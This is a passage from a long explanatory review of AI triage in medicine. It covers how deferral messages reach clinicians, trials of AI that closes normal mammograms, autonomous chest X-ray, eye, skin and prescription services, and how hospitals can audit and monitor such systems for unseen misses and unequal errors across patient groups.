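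The AI's opinion can also reach the doctor in other ways. If the same AI score sets the order of the reading list, a doctor who receives a deferred film marked urgent will guess that the AI suspected something, and she may take an unmarked film to be normal. Coloured marks on the image or a stated probability have the same effect. A system that intends the doctor to read a film without knowing the AI's opinion has to remove all of these cues, or base the film's priority on something else, such as the patient's breathing rate. When the deferral rule determines that advice will help this doctor on this case, the system should show it openly as advice.

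For the 3 a.m. film, the message could read: "The AI gave no result for this film because movement blurred the image. This does not mean the film is normal. The AI has not checked for collapsed lung, pneumonia or heart failure." A hospital could add how often deferred films turn out to show disease, which would be one in three in the first section's example. Adding this figure might correct the impression that a deferral is good news, but it could also cause more false alarms, and none of these studies has tested it.

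Sending clinicians no message with a deferred case can make them behave as if there were no AI, but only briefly. Once a doctor learns that the system closes the clearly normal films, she can infer that every film on her list was deferred. In the wildlife study, people also did worse without a message than with a plain notice.

A hospital can hardly test such changes on its own patients. If it randomly assigned deferred cases to two wordings, it would need about 300 cases with disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 31% and 42%. If clinicians missed only 3% with one wording and 4% with the other, it would need about 5,300 in each group. At 90 deferred films with disease per 1,000 night films, filling both groups would take about 118,000 night films. The practical way to compare messages before using one is therefore to try them on difficult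 test cases, on which clinicians make many more errors, even though people behave somewhat differently in a test.

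## Services in which the AI closes cases without a clinician

A case that the AI closes needs no hand-off message, because no clinician sees it. Most of these services use rule-out, in which the AI closes every case it scores below a low-risk threshold and clinicians read the rest. The AI can therefore issue a normal result alone, but a person still makes every diagnosis of disease. Rule-out suits screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. Vara, a Berlin company that sells mammography software, says about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one.

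Suppose 10,000 women have a screening mammogram and 60 of them have cancer. The AI closes 6,000 of the mammograms, including those of three women with cancer.

| | Mammograms | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Closed by the AI | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Read by radiologists | 4,000 | 57 | 1.4% |

Radiologists also miss cancers, so they might not have found all three that the AI missed. Suppose two readers working without AI would find 45 of the 60 cancers, including two of the three in the mammograms that the AI closed. By closing those 6,000 mammograms, the service then misses two cancers that the readers would have found. Without AI, the readers would have found 43 of the other 57. If they now find 45 of those 57, perhaps because they have more time or AI support, the service detects as many cancers as before with 40% of the reading.

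Assuming that readers catch 45 out of 60 cancers is not harsh on them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography system in the English screening programme, followed women for 39 months. The first reader had caught 43.7% of the cancers found in that time, and the AI caught 54.1% with slightly lower specificity. Many of the missed cancers may have been invisible or absent on the day of the mammogram, so neither figure shows how many a careful reader could have found.

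### Choosing the threshold

With a higher threshold, the AI closes more mammograms, and the additional ones are more likely to show cancer than those already closed. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (2024) found this in data from 99,489 women in Norway's screening programme, among whom radiologists had found 688 cancers. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the rate of cancer among the examinations that each increase in the threshold adds.

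| What the AI would close | Share closed | Cancers closed | Cancers among the added examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 | 1 in 3,677 |
| Scores 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 | 1 in 2,550 |
| Also scores 8 and 9 in the densest breasts | 72.1% | 23 | 1 in 634 |
| Also scores 8 and 9 in the next densest group | 77.0% | 33 | 1 in 490 |

The last step raises the total share of cancers in the cases the AI closes from 3.3% to 4.8%. It misses one more cancer for every 490 additional mammograms that nobody has to read, a much higher rate than in the first step. These rates are rough because they are based on so few cancers. They also count only cancers that the radiologists found, so they estimate what the service would miss compared with human reading and leave out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists would miss.

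A more recent Norwegian study looked at tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that takes images from several angles. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that the AI in this study could have removed about 70% of 30,724 examinations from the reading list while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

Services often decide how much work they want to save before they know the risk. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), one research group chose its cut-off in advance so that the AI would close about half of the examinations. Vara likewise calibrated its software to label an average of 60% of examinations as normal. In terms of the earlier cost example, this fixes the number of readings without stating the implied cost of a missed cancer.

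A threshold also has to suit the local equipment and population. Researchers connected Google's system to 12 screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The incoming data differed from the data used to set the threshold, so they had to set it again. In a rule-out service, a general fall in scores would make the AI close more mammograms than planned, including more with cancer.

### A harder reading list

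Radiologists who read only the 4,000 remaining mammograms would recall a larger share of them than if they read all 10,000, even if they don't change how they read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the difference. It reports on PRAIM, the largest study of AI in breast screening, which ran at 12 German sites with Vara's software. Of the women in the AI group, 4.5% were recalled, meaning they were invited back for further tests. Among the mammograms that the AI had not labelled normal, the recall rate works out at 9.2%. A programme that checks its radiologists' recall rates would therefore have to reset its limits after introducing rule-out, or it would suspect careful readers of recalling too many women.

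Radiologists may also change their threshold for recalling a woman, and to some extent they should. Suppose a faint shadow means a 2% chance of cancer on the full list. If the AI's score and the radiologist's impression were related only because both respond to cancer, the same shadow would mean a 4.7% chance on the shorter list, because the AI did not close the case. The real increase is smaller, since the AI and the radiologist react to many of the same features. Radiologists who account for it will recall more borderline cases, finding more cancers and alarming more healthy women.

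Habit may have an effect in the same direction, since the decline in suspicion that Backmann and colleagues found over a long batch could be weaker when the list has more than twice the rate of cancer.

In PRAIM, radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read a mammogram labelled normal and 67 seconds to read any other. On these averages, closing the 59% labelled normal would save only about 46% of the reading time. The quick cases may also give readers some rest. Without them, a radiologist who used to alternate between easy and difficult mammograms would read mostly difficult ones, and a reading rate measured before the change would overstate how many she can read in an hour.

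### Trials in which radiologists saw every mammogram

CoDoC's mammography results were retrospective, but several screening programmes have since tested AI prospectively. Most of these tests used fewer human readers, but at least one still read each woman's mammogram.

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. This rate is the best available measure of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in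 January 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was just below that limit, so AI-supported reading counted as no worse. The trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

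Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of about 80,000 women found similar recall rates, 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. The gain in detection is hard to interpret because the published rates imply about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm.

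ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested the AI as a replacement for one of the two readers by comparing both arrangements on the same women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. According to Eisemann and colleagues, recalls were 4% lower with the AI.

PRAIM was much larger, with 461,818 women, but it did not assign them to groups at random. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it. In the reading list, the viewer labelled examinations that were likely normal. It also showed an alert when a radiologist called a mammogram normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, so that the radiologist could look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer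 diagnoses.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive. The adjusted recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 in the control group.

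Without this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Some radiologists had been reading the mammograms labelled normal in the AI viewer and then switching to their old software for the rest, which left the control group with a larger share of suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they learned of this, and several other methods gave similar results. PRAIM, like MASAI, found higher detection with AI, but it is weak evidence that AI reduces recalls.

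In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI acted as an extra reader after the usual human ones. If they decided not to recall a woman and the AI disagreed, senior readers reviewed the case, and these reviews found 11 more cancers. An IT error kept the images of 29.1% of the women from reaching the AI. Those women missed only this extra check, because the usual readers had already assessed their mammograms. In a rule-out service, a mammogram with no AI result has to go to a radiologist, because software that treats a missing result as a low score could close thousands of unread examinations.

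Britain has since begun a much larger trial. In November 2026, NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The trial will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two. A specialist will still look at every scan, so the trial will not show what happens when AI reads scans alone.

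### Trials in which the AI closed mammograms

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closest to testing rule-out in practice. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that researchers applied two strategies to each of 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, closed those scoring 1 to 7, and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support.

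| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings. But it would have recalled about 190 more healthy women for further tests, too many to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading.

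The two strategies together found 252 cancers, including 24 found only by standard reading and 54 found only by the AI strategy. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, the AI had closed 11, about one for every 1,800 examinations it closed, and the radiologists had missed the other 13. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a statement from the company that makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. This leaves out the 13 that radiologists missed in the AI strategy. Including them makes the comparison 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

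Those 11 cancers correspond to the three in the invented example, and most were hard to see. In 91% of them, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer, according to ScreenPoint Medical. A programme with a single reader would probably have missed several of them anyway. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, although the trial included fewer of those than ordinary mammograms. That is about one cancer per 1,000 closed tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 closed mammograms. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to set a separate threshold for each type of image.

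AITIC compared two whole strategies, so it cannot show that closing cases improves detection. All the additional cancers came from examinations that radiologists read with AI support. Closing the other examinations could only reduce the number of cancers found, and a service in which radiologists read everything with AI support might have found a few more than 228. The benefits of closing cases are less work and fewer false alarms.

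PRAIM provides a rough estimate of how many cancers such a service would miss and how many recalls it would avoid. In its AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If the AI had closed those cases, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women without cancer a recall, or about 94 for each cancer missed. In Eisemann and colleagues' simulation of this arrangement, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls were 15% lower.

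However, the label may have affected how carefully the radiologists looked. Radiologists in the control group, who read without the AI viewer, found 25 cancers among 107,164 such mammograms, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group the rate was 1.3 per 10,000. Automation bias could explain the difference, although recalls were slightly more common in the AI group, which is evidence against it. The women and radiologists also differed between the groups, and some radiologists in the control group had seen the label in the reading list before they switched software. The control group's higher rate is the more cautious estimate of the cancers a rule-out service would miss, but it may still be too low if seeing the label made some of that group's radiologists less careful.

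Neither study followed women whose mammograms were read only by the AI. Every woman in AITIC also had standard double reading, which protected her but meant that later interval cancers could not be attributed to one strategy. PRAIM's follow-up for interval cancers had not finished when its results were published. All of these counts therefore leave out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

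### Vara's certificate for autonomous triage

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a European certificate that allows its software to report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The press release, reproduced in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), describes it as the world's first such certificate for breast AI. The Class IIb certificate, issued under the EU's medical device rules, covers only organised screening of the general population, so it excludes women who come to a clinic with a lump. The AI may close examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others.

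Vara attributes the certificate mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets the operating point at each site and tracks changes in the mammography equipment, daily performance signals, and detection and recall rates. If any of these leaves its defined limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every mammogram. The site therefore needs enough radiologists in reserve to do this at short notice. In the example, their reading list would grow overnight from 4,000 mammograms to 10,000. A programme that had cut its staff to match the shorter list could not sustain this safeguard for long.

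The CE mark for Vara's software covers more than the published evidence supports. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, which Vara presents as an important part of the evidence, tested AI as an aid to double reading. It also notes that Vara has not named the organisation that assessed the software. That organisation may have seen unpublished data, so its decision was not necessarily wrong, but outsiders can't check whether the data included women whose mammograms only the AI read.

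No programme has to use the new mode. Vara does not expect immediate adoption and says any rollout will follow national guidelines. Germany's screening programme is governed by a binding guideline and has two radiologists read every mammogram. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, is in the opposite position, with a prospective trial of rule-out but no certificate for it. The company states that neither its European certificate nor its US clearance covers autonomous use.

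### The dispute in New York

Mitchell Katz is a physician who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a panel discussion in March 2026, he said he was prepared to start replacing radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. His main example was breast screening, where the AI would read mammograms first and radiologists would see only those it flagged as abnormal. Futurism reports that he said this would bring "major savings". Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancers.

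Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death, and accused hospital administrators of being easily duped by AI companies. In a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health services, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, was more moderate, saying that it welcomed technology that strengthens physicians' expertise and judgement but not technology that replaces them.

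Suhail's prediction goes further than the evidence. In AITIC, almost the same arrangement found more cancers than two radiologists working without AI. Some women would be harmed because the AI closed a mammogram on which a radiologist would have caught their cancer. A fair judgement also has to include the women whose cancers radiologists now miss.

Katz's claim that this could happen "at this moment" is no better supported. The extra cancers in AITIC were found by having two radiologists read each remaining examination with AI support. US hospitals normally have one radiologist read each mammogram, and a plan meant to save money is unlikely to add a second. With one reader for the remaining cases, the gain might be smaller or disappear. But rule-out also loses fewer cancers when it replaces a single reader, because one reader would have missed more of the cancers in the cases the AI closes.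 A US trial would be needed to determine which effect is larger.

As a further reason for concern, Futurism cites a Stanford study in which general-purpose AI models scored well on chest X-ray tests and wrote convincing descriptions of findings without receiving the images. This is a serious reason for caution about using such models to read scans, and a reason to check that an image has arrived before accepting any result. The study has little bearing on Transpara or Vara, which are specialised image classifiers that produce a score.

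The argument is also partly about jobs, and past experience is a reason for caution about predictions that AI will replace clinicians. According to Semafor, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, but their number in the US has grown since.

### Normal chest X-rays

In Europe, software is already allowed to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes the company's ChestLink software, which has a Class IIb certificate and issues reports only for healthy patients. Any X-ray that it does not classify as normal goes to a radiologist. Oxipit says it set this limit partly because radiologists often disagree about how to report what they see.

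RSNA summarised a 2024 study in which Louis Plesner and colleagues tested how many films an AI could close. The study covered 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, with a median age of 72. At thresholds that kept sensitivity at 98% or above, the AI could correctly close between about a quarter and a half of the unremarkable films. It made fewer critical misses than the original radiology reports, but its mistakes were more serious on average. Plesner thought they were more serious because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account, and concluded that an AI that reports films as normal has to be more sensitive than a radiologist.

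The study was retrospective and measured agreement with expert readers rather than patient outcomes. It also suggests limited savings in hospitals, because most of the patients had abnormal films. The breathless patient's film at 3 a.m. would be a poor candidate for closing even with a low score, since a normal film does not explain the breathlessness.

### Diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The Next Web describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result that no clinician interprets. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient returns for another test in a year.

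A third possible result is that the photographs are too poor to grade. The operator can retake them, after widening the pupils with drops if necessary, but a patient whose images remain ungradable also has to see a specialist. Small pupils and cataracts make photographs worse and are common in people with long-standing diabetes, so patients with ungradable images may be at higher risk than average. Treating them as disease-free would send some of the people most likely to need treatment home for a year.

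Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, led the trial that supported the authorisation. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software with a specialist reading centre's grading of more detailed images. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, and the software could grade 96.1% of the participants whose images the reading centre could grade. Sensitivity covers only patients who got a result, so it has to be reported with the share of ungradable images.

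A wrong normal result matters less in retinopathy screening than in an emergency, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the next annual test gives another chance to detect it, as long as the patient comes back.

### Skin lesions

In England, DERM, software from Skin Analytics, assesses suspicious moles and patches of skin for some patients. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens, and the software estimates its type. Lesions that may be cancer go to a dermatologist, as do those the software isn't designed to assess, such as lesions under a nail. The service can discharge patients whose lesions the software classifies as benign. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on new treatments and technology, supported DERM's use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence.

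When AI software assesses skin lesions that have already worried a doctor, cancer is more common than in screening, and a wrong discharge is more likely to matter. The main outcomes are how many cancers the software refers and how many dermatology appointments it avoids. Referred cancers are fairly easy to verify because dermatologists biopsy them. Dermatologists rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless, so the accuracy of discharges is often judged by a dermatologist's opinion of the same photograph.

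### Prescription renewals and other language-model services

Language models have begun to close cases as well. In January 2026, Utah started a pilot that lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The software asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, and the pilot excludes controlled substances such as opioid painkillers. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software handled that class alone.

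In these services, a case goes to a doctor because of what the patient reports or because the request falls outside the rules, rather than because an image score exceeds a threshold. The software depends on patients answering honestly and completely. A patient who forgets to mention a new heart medicine may get a prescription renewal that a doctor with the full record would have refused, even if the model is well calibrated.

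Doctronic's main published figure was that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent care involves different decisions from renewals, so the figure is only indirect evidence about the safety of renewals. The harms that matter for renewals are drug interactions, overdue blood tests, and doses missed because a refused request waits too long for a doctor. Measuring these harms would require following patients for months after the software approved or refused the prescription.

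The Next Web reports that the NHS also allows an AI physiotherapist from the company Flok Health to work unsupervised. In both services, patients can report a problem. A patient whose back pain gets worse can ask for a human physiotherapist, and one who feels dizzy on a renewed drug can call a doctor. A woman whose cancer was missed on a mammogram cannot raise the problem in this way. Patient reports catch some errors after they happen, provided that the patient notices the problem and can easily reach a person.

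## Monitoring: errors nobody sees and unequal errors between patient groups

When an AI closes a case alone, the hospital often never learns whether the result was right. It finds out mainly for cases that clinicians read, a problem known as selective feedback. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this problem to verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. Verification bias can make a test's measured accuracy wrong when only selected patients get the examination that settles the diagnosis.

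In the first section's example, the AI closed 730 of 1,000 night films and deferred 270 to the doctor, who found disease in 85. The hospital's log therefore records 85 patients with disease, and the AI had called all 85 films abnormal, so its sensitivity calculated from the log is 100%. Its true sensitivity is 90%, because ten of the 100 diseased films are among the 730 that nobody read.

Something similar nearly happened with DERM, the skin lesion software used in England. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers its first three months at a hospital where a dermatologist reviewed every case that the software would have discharged. These reviews led to biopsies that found four cancers the software had labelled benign. Its reported sensitivity was 95.3%, or about 142 of 149 cancers confirmed by biopsy,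 and these four were among the seven it missed. Without the reviews, the four would have been absent from the data and the sensitivity would have appeared to be 98%. Even 95.3% may be too high, because the 231 lesions that the reviewers discharged were not biopsied.

### Resetting the cut-off and retraining the model

The night log can never show that the cut-off is already too high, because it contains nothing about the films below it. A manager who reads the log sees perfect sensitivity and 185 apparent false alarms in 270 deferrals (180 healthy films and five on which the doctor missed disease), so the obvious response is to raise the cut-off and let the AI close more films. The doctor has read the films just above the cut-off, so the log does give a fair estimate of how many more diseased films the AI would close after a small increase.

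Retraining on the log can do more damage. If the hospital counts every closed film as normal, the model learns from the ten missed films that such films are healthy. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) describes the same loss of information in medical publications and databases, where findings that nobody looked for can become indistinguishable from confirmed negatives. If the hospital left out the closed films, a third of the remaining films would show disease instead of a tenth, so the model would learn to overestimate disease in ordinary patients. It would also still see no examples of the disease it confidently misses.

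The queue algorithm by Saketos and colleagues uses cautious estimates, which make premature confidence less likely, but accepted AI answers still produce no feedback. A hospital has to get that feedback another way, and at a minimum its records should distinguish films that a clinician found normal from films that the AI closed and nobody checked.

### A silent trial before launch

Looking for misses takes the least extra work before launch, while clinicians still read every case. In a silent trial, the AI runs on live patient data but clinicians can't see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in 16 countries.

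At the example's 73% coverage, a silent trial on about 4,100 films would include 3,000 that the AI would have closed. The hospital already pays for a clinician to read each of these. The extra work is a second look at the films where the AI and the clinician disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends sampling the agreements because the AI and the clinician may have made the same error.

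An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* first ran its software silently, then used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety documentation. Software can also keep running silently in part of a service after launch. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language model that checked clinicians' decisions at Penda Health's clinics. Half the clinicians saw its alerts. For the other half, the system only logged the alerts it would have shown, which gave Penda a comparison group.

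A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to a deferral or to a worklist with the easy cases removed. It also can't detect problems that begin after the trial ends. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of deployed systems, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice.

### Random audits of closed cases

After clinicians stop reading the cases that the AI closes, the hospital can still have them read a sample. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, because the usual checks compare one radiologist's report with another's, which is impossible when no radiologist reports the film. They consider incident reports insufficient because staff report few problems with medical devices.

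An audit could work as follows:

1. The system picks closed cases at random, whatever their score. A hospital may also want to check risky cases, such as those just below the cut-off, but it should analyse them separately.
2. It mixes them into an ordinary reading list without the AI's result, so that the reader doesn't know which films are audits.
3. A second reader settles any finding that contradicts the AI.
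4. The hospital calculates the miss rate among the random cases and an upper limit for the true rate.

The upper limit matters most when the audit finds nothing. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of finding no misses in $n$ random cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

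| Audits with no misses | 95% upper limit for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A small audit therefore gives little reassurance. In the example, 1.4% of the closed films show disease, but an audit of 100 closed films would find no disease about a quarter of the time.

Even a service with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of 3,000 clean audits. After one miss, the hospital needs about 4,700 audits in total to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that auditors recognise every miss. If they recognise only three quarters, the hospital needs 4,000 clean audits instead of 3,000.

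The limit has to suit the disease as well. In the earlier screening example, the AI closed 6,000 mammograms from a group that included 60 women with cancer. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean six missed cancers, a tenth of the total. To show that the AI misses no more than a twentieth of the cancers, reviewers would have to read all 6,000 mammograms it closed and find none missed.

### An audit of a live service

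*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few large audits of a system in use. The system, ARDA, had screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. About once a quarter, the team randomly selected about 400 images from all uses of the software, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. The published results cover 4,537 patients from 45 sites.

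The graders found severe or proliferative retinopathy, the stages most likely to cause blindness, in 146 images. ARDA had graded four of these as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so no severe case went unreferred. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the share of severe cases that ARDA misses is about 2%. At the rate found in the audit, about 22,200 of the 600,000 people screened had severe disease, so ARDA could have missed up to roughly 450 of them even though the audit found no missed cases. None of the 2,916 images that ARDA graded as showing no or mild retinopathy was severe, which puts the upper limit on severe cases among images with those grades at about 1 in 1,000.

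ARDA did worse on a broader category that includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and failed to refer 3.7% of those patients. The audit also left out images on which the three graders could not agree, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Several of the researchers work for Google or Verily, the companies behind ARDA. They call the process costly but recommend that all such companies publish their results.

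### What an audit costs

Audits use the time that routing was meant to save. At 10 films an hour, one reader would need 300 hours for 3,000 audits. In the example, routing saves 730 readings per 1,000 films, and auditing 5% of the closed films requires about 37 readings. That workload is manageable, but reaching 3,000 audits would take 82,000 films. The West Virginia hospital described earlier handled about 5,400 readings a year, so it would need about 15 years. If it audited every closed film, it would reach 3,000 audits in about nine months, but routing would save no readings during that time.

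Small hospitals therefore have to pool their audits or accept a looser limit. Pooling works only if the software performs similarly at each site, and differences in equipment can prevent that. Reading audit films could also benefit radiologists and trainees. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists some random normal films to maintain their sense of what normal looks like, and having trainees read films that the AI has called normal.

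### Later diagnoses

A hospital can also find misses by linking closed cases to later records, such as return visits, new scans and cancer registries. This covers every closed case and takes little clinician time. The relevant period is a few days for a collapsed lung but years for breast cancer, as with the interval cancers in the Swedish MASAI trial. When later records show disease, a radiologist should reread the patient's original film mixed in with films of patients who stayed well, because knowing the outcome makes a faint shadow look obvious. Some of the original films will prove to have been normal when the AI closed the cases.

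Linkage is too slow to stop a sudden failure, and it has its own selection problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* points out that testing depends on patients' characteristics, clinicians' judgement and available resources. A normal result makes further tests less likely, and patients who struggle to get a second appointment will have fewer recorded misses, even if the AI misses more of their disease.

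### Alarms on the deferral rate

A change in the deferral rate is visible within days because nobody needs to know the right answers. One way to set the alarm is statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes as an option for clinical AI. If the usual deferral rate is $p$, a common choice of limits for $n$ cases is

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

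For a usual deferral rate of 27%, the limits are about 23% and 31% over 1,000 films, but 8% and 46% over a night with 50. Nightly figures can therefore reveal only a breakdown, and smaller changes take weeks to detect. A fall in the rate deserves a faster response than a rise, because nobody notices when the AI closes more cases itself, whereas extra deferrals soon annoy the clinicians who receive them.

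An alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large change in a model's inputs may be harmless, and cites research in which recalibration made matters worse because it corrected for the wrong kind of change. During a flu season, for example, more films really are abnormal. A hospital that blames the scanner and scales the scores down will close more films of sick patients. A harmful change can also fail to trigger an alarm, since the deferral rate can stay at 27% while the AI defers more films of healthy patients and fewer of sick ones.

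Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe in detail such monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, where 17 imaging algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. The team tracks how often each algorithm runs, technical failures, changes in scanners and patients, and user comments. Two algorithms dropped to zero runs. One stopped because someone had renamed a scan type, so the images no longer matched the routing rules. The other stopped because an infrastructure change had cut off the images.

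Another algorithm, which outlines arteries for 3D images, kept failing. Each failure looked like a separate problem until an annual review traced most of them to new CT scanners that produced larger images with thinner slices. When the AI's outline was missing, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes instead of 19.

These were technical and routing faults, and the published results include no missed diagnoses. Similar alarms would detect that a rule-out system had stopped receiving films. But because the algorithms mostly measure or process images for people who then check the output, Mayo's experience doesn't show whether such alarms would detect a rule-out system that had begun to miss disease.

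A hospital should decide in advance what happens when an alarm goes off. On the platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), the model returns to silent testing when a limit is breached, and the platform reverts to an earlier state if the problem persists. For a service that closes cases, this means clinicians read every case again, which is also the fallback in Vara's monitoring system.

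### Uneven confidence between patient groups

The overall miss rate can be low even when the rate in one group of patients is high, and deferral can widen the difference. Suppose a model reads 900 films of adults and 100 of small children, and defers the ones it is least confident about to the night doctor, who is right on 95% of the adult films and 65% of the children's.

| | Adults | Children | All |
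|---|---|---|---|
| Right without deferral | 810 of 900 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 88% |
| Films deferred | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Right among the films the model keeps | 680 of 700 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 95% |
| Right after the doctor reads the rest | 870 of 900 (97%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | 94% |

Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 94%, but accuracy for children falls. The model is confident about most of its errors on children, so few of those errors are deferred. Of the 40 children's films that go to the doctor, the model had read 30 correctly, and she reads fewer than 30 correctly.

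*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) compared groups' accuracy on the cases a model keeps. Across five datasets, average accuracy on these cases rose as the model withheld more answers, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than others or even lost accuracy. On a language task, withholding half the answers raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst.

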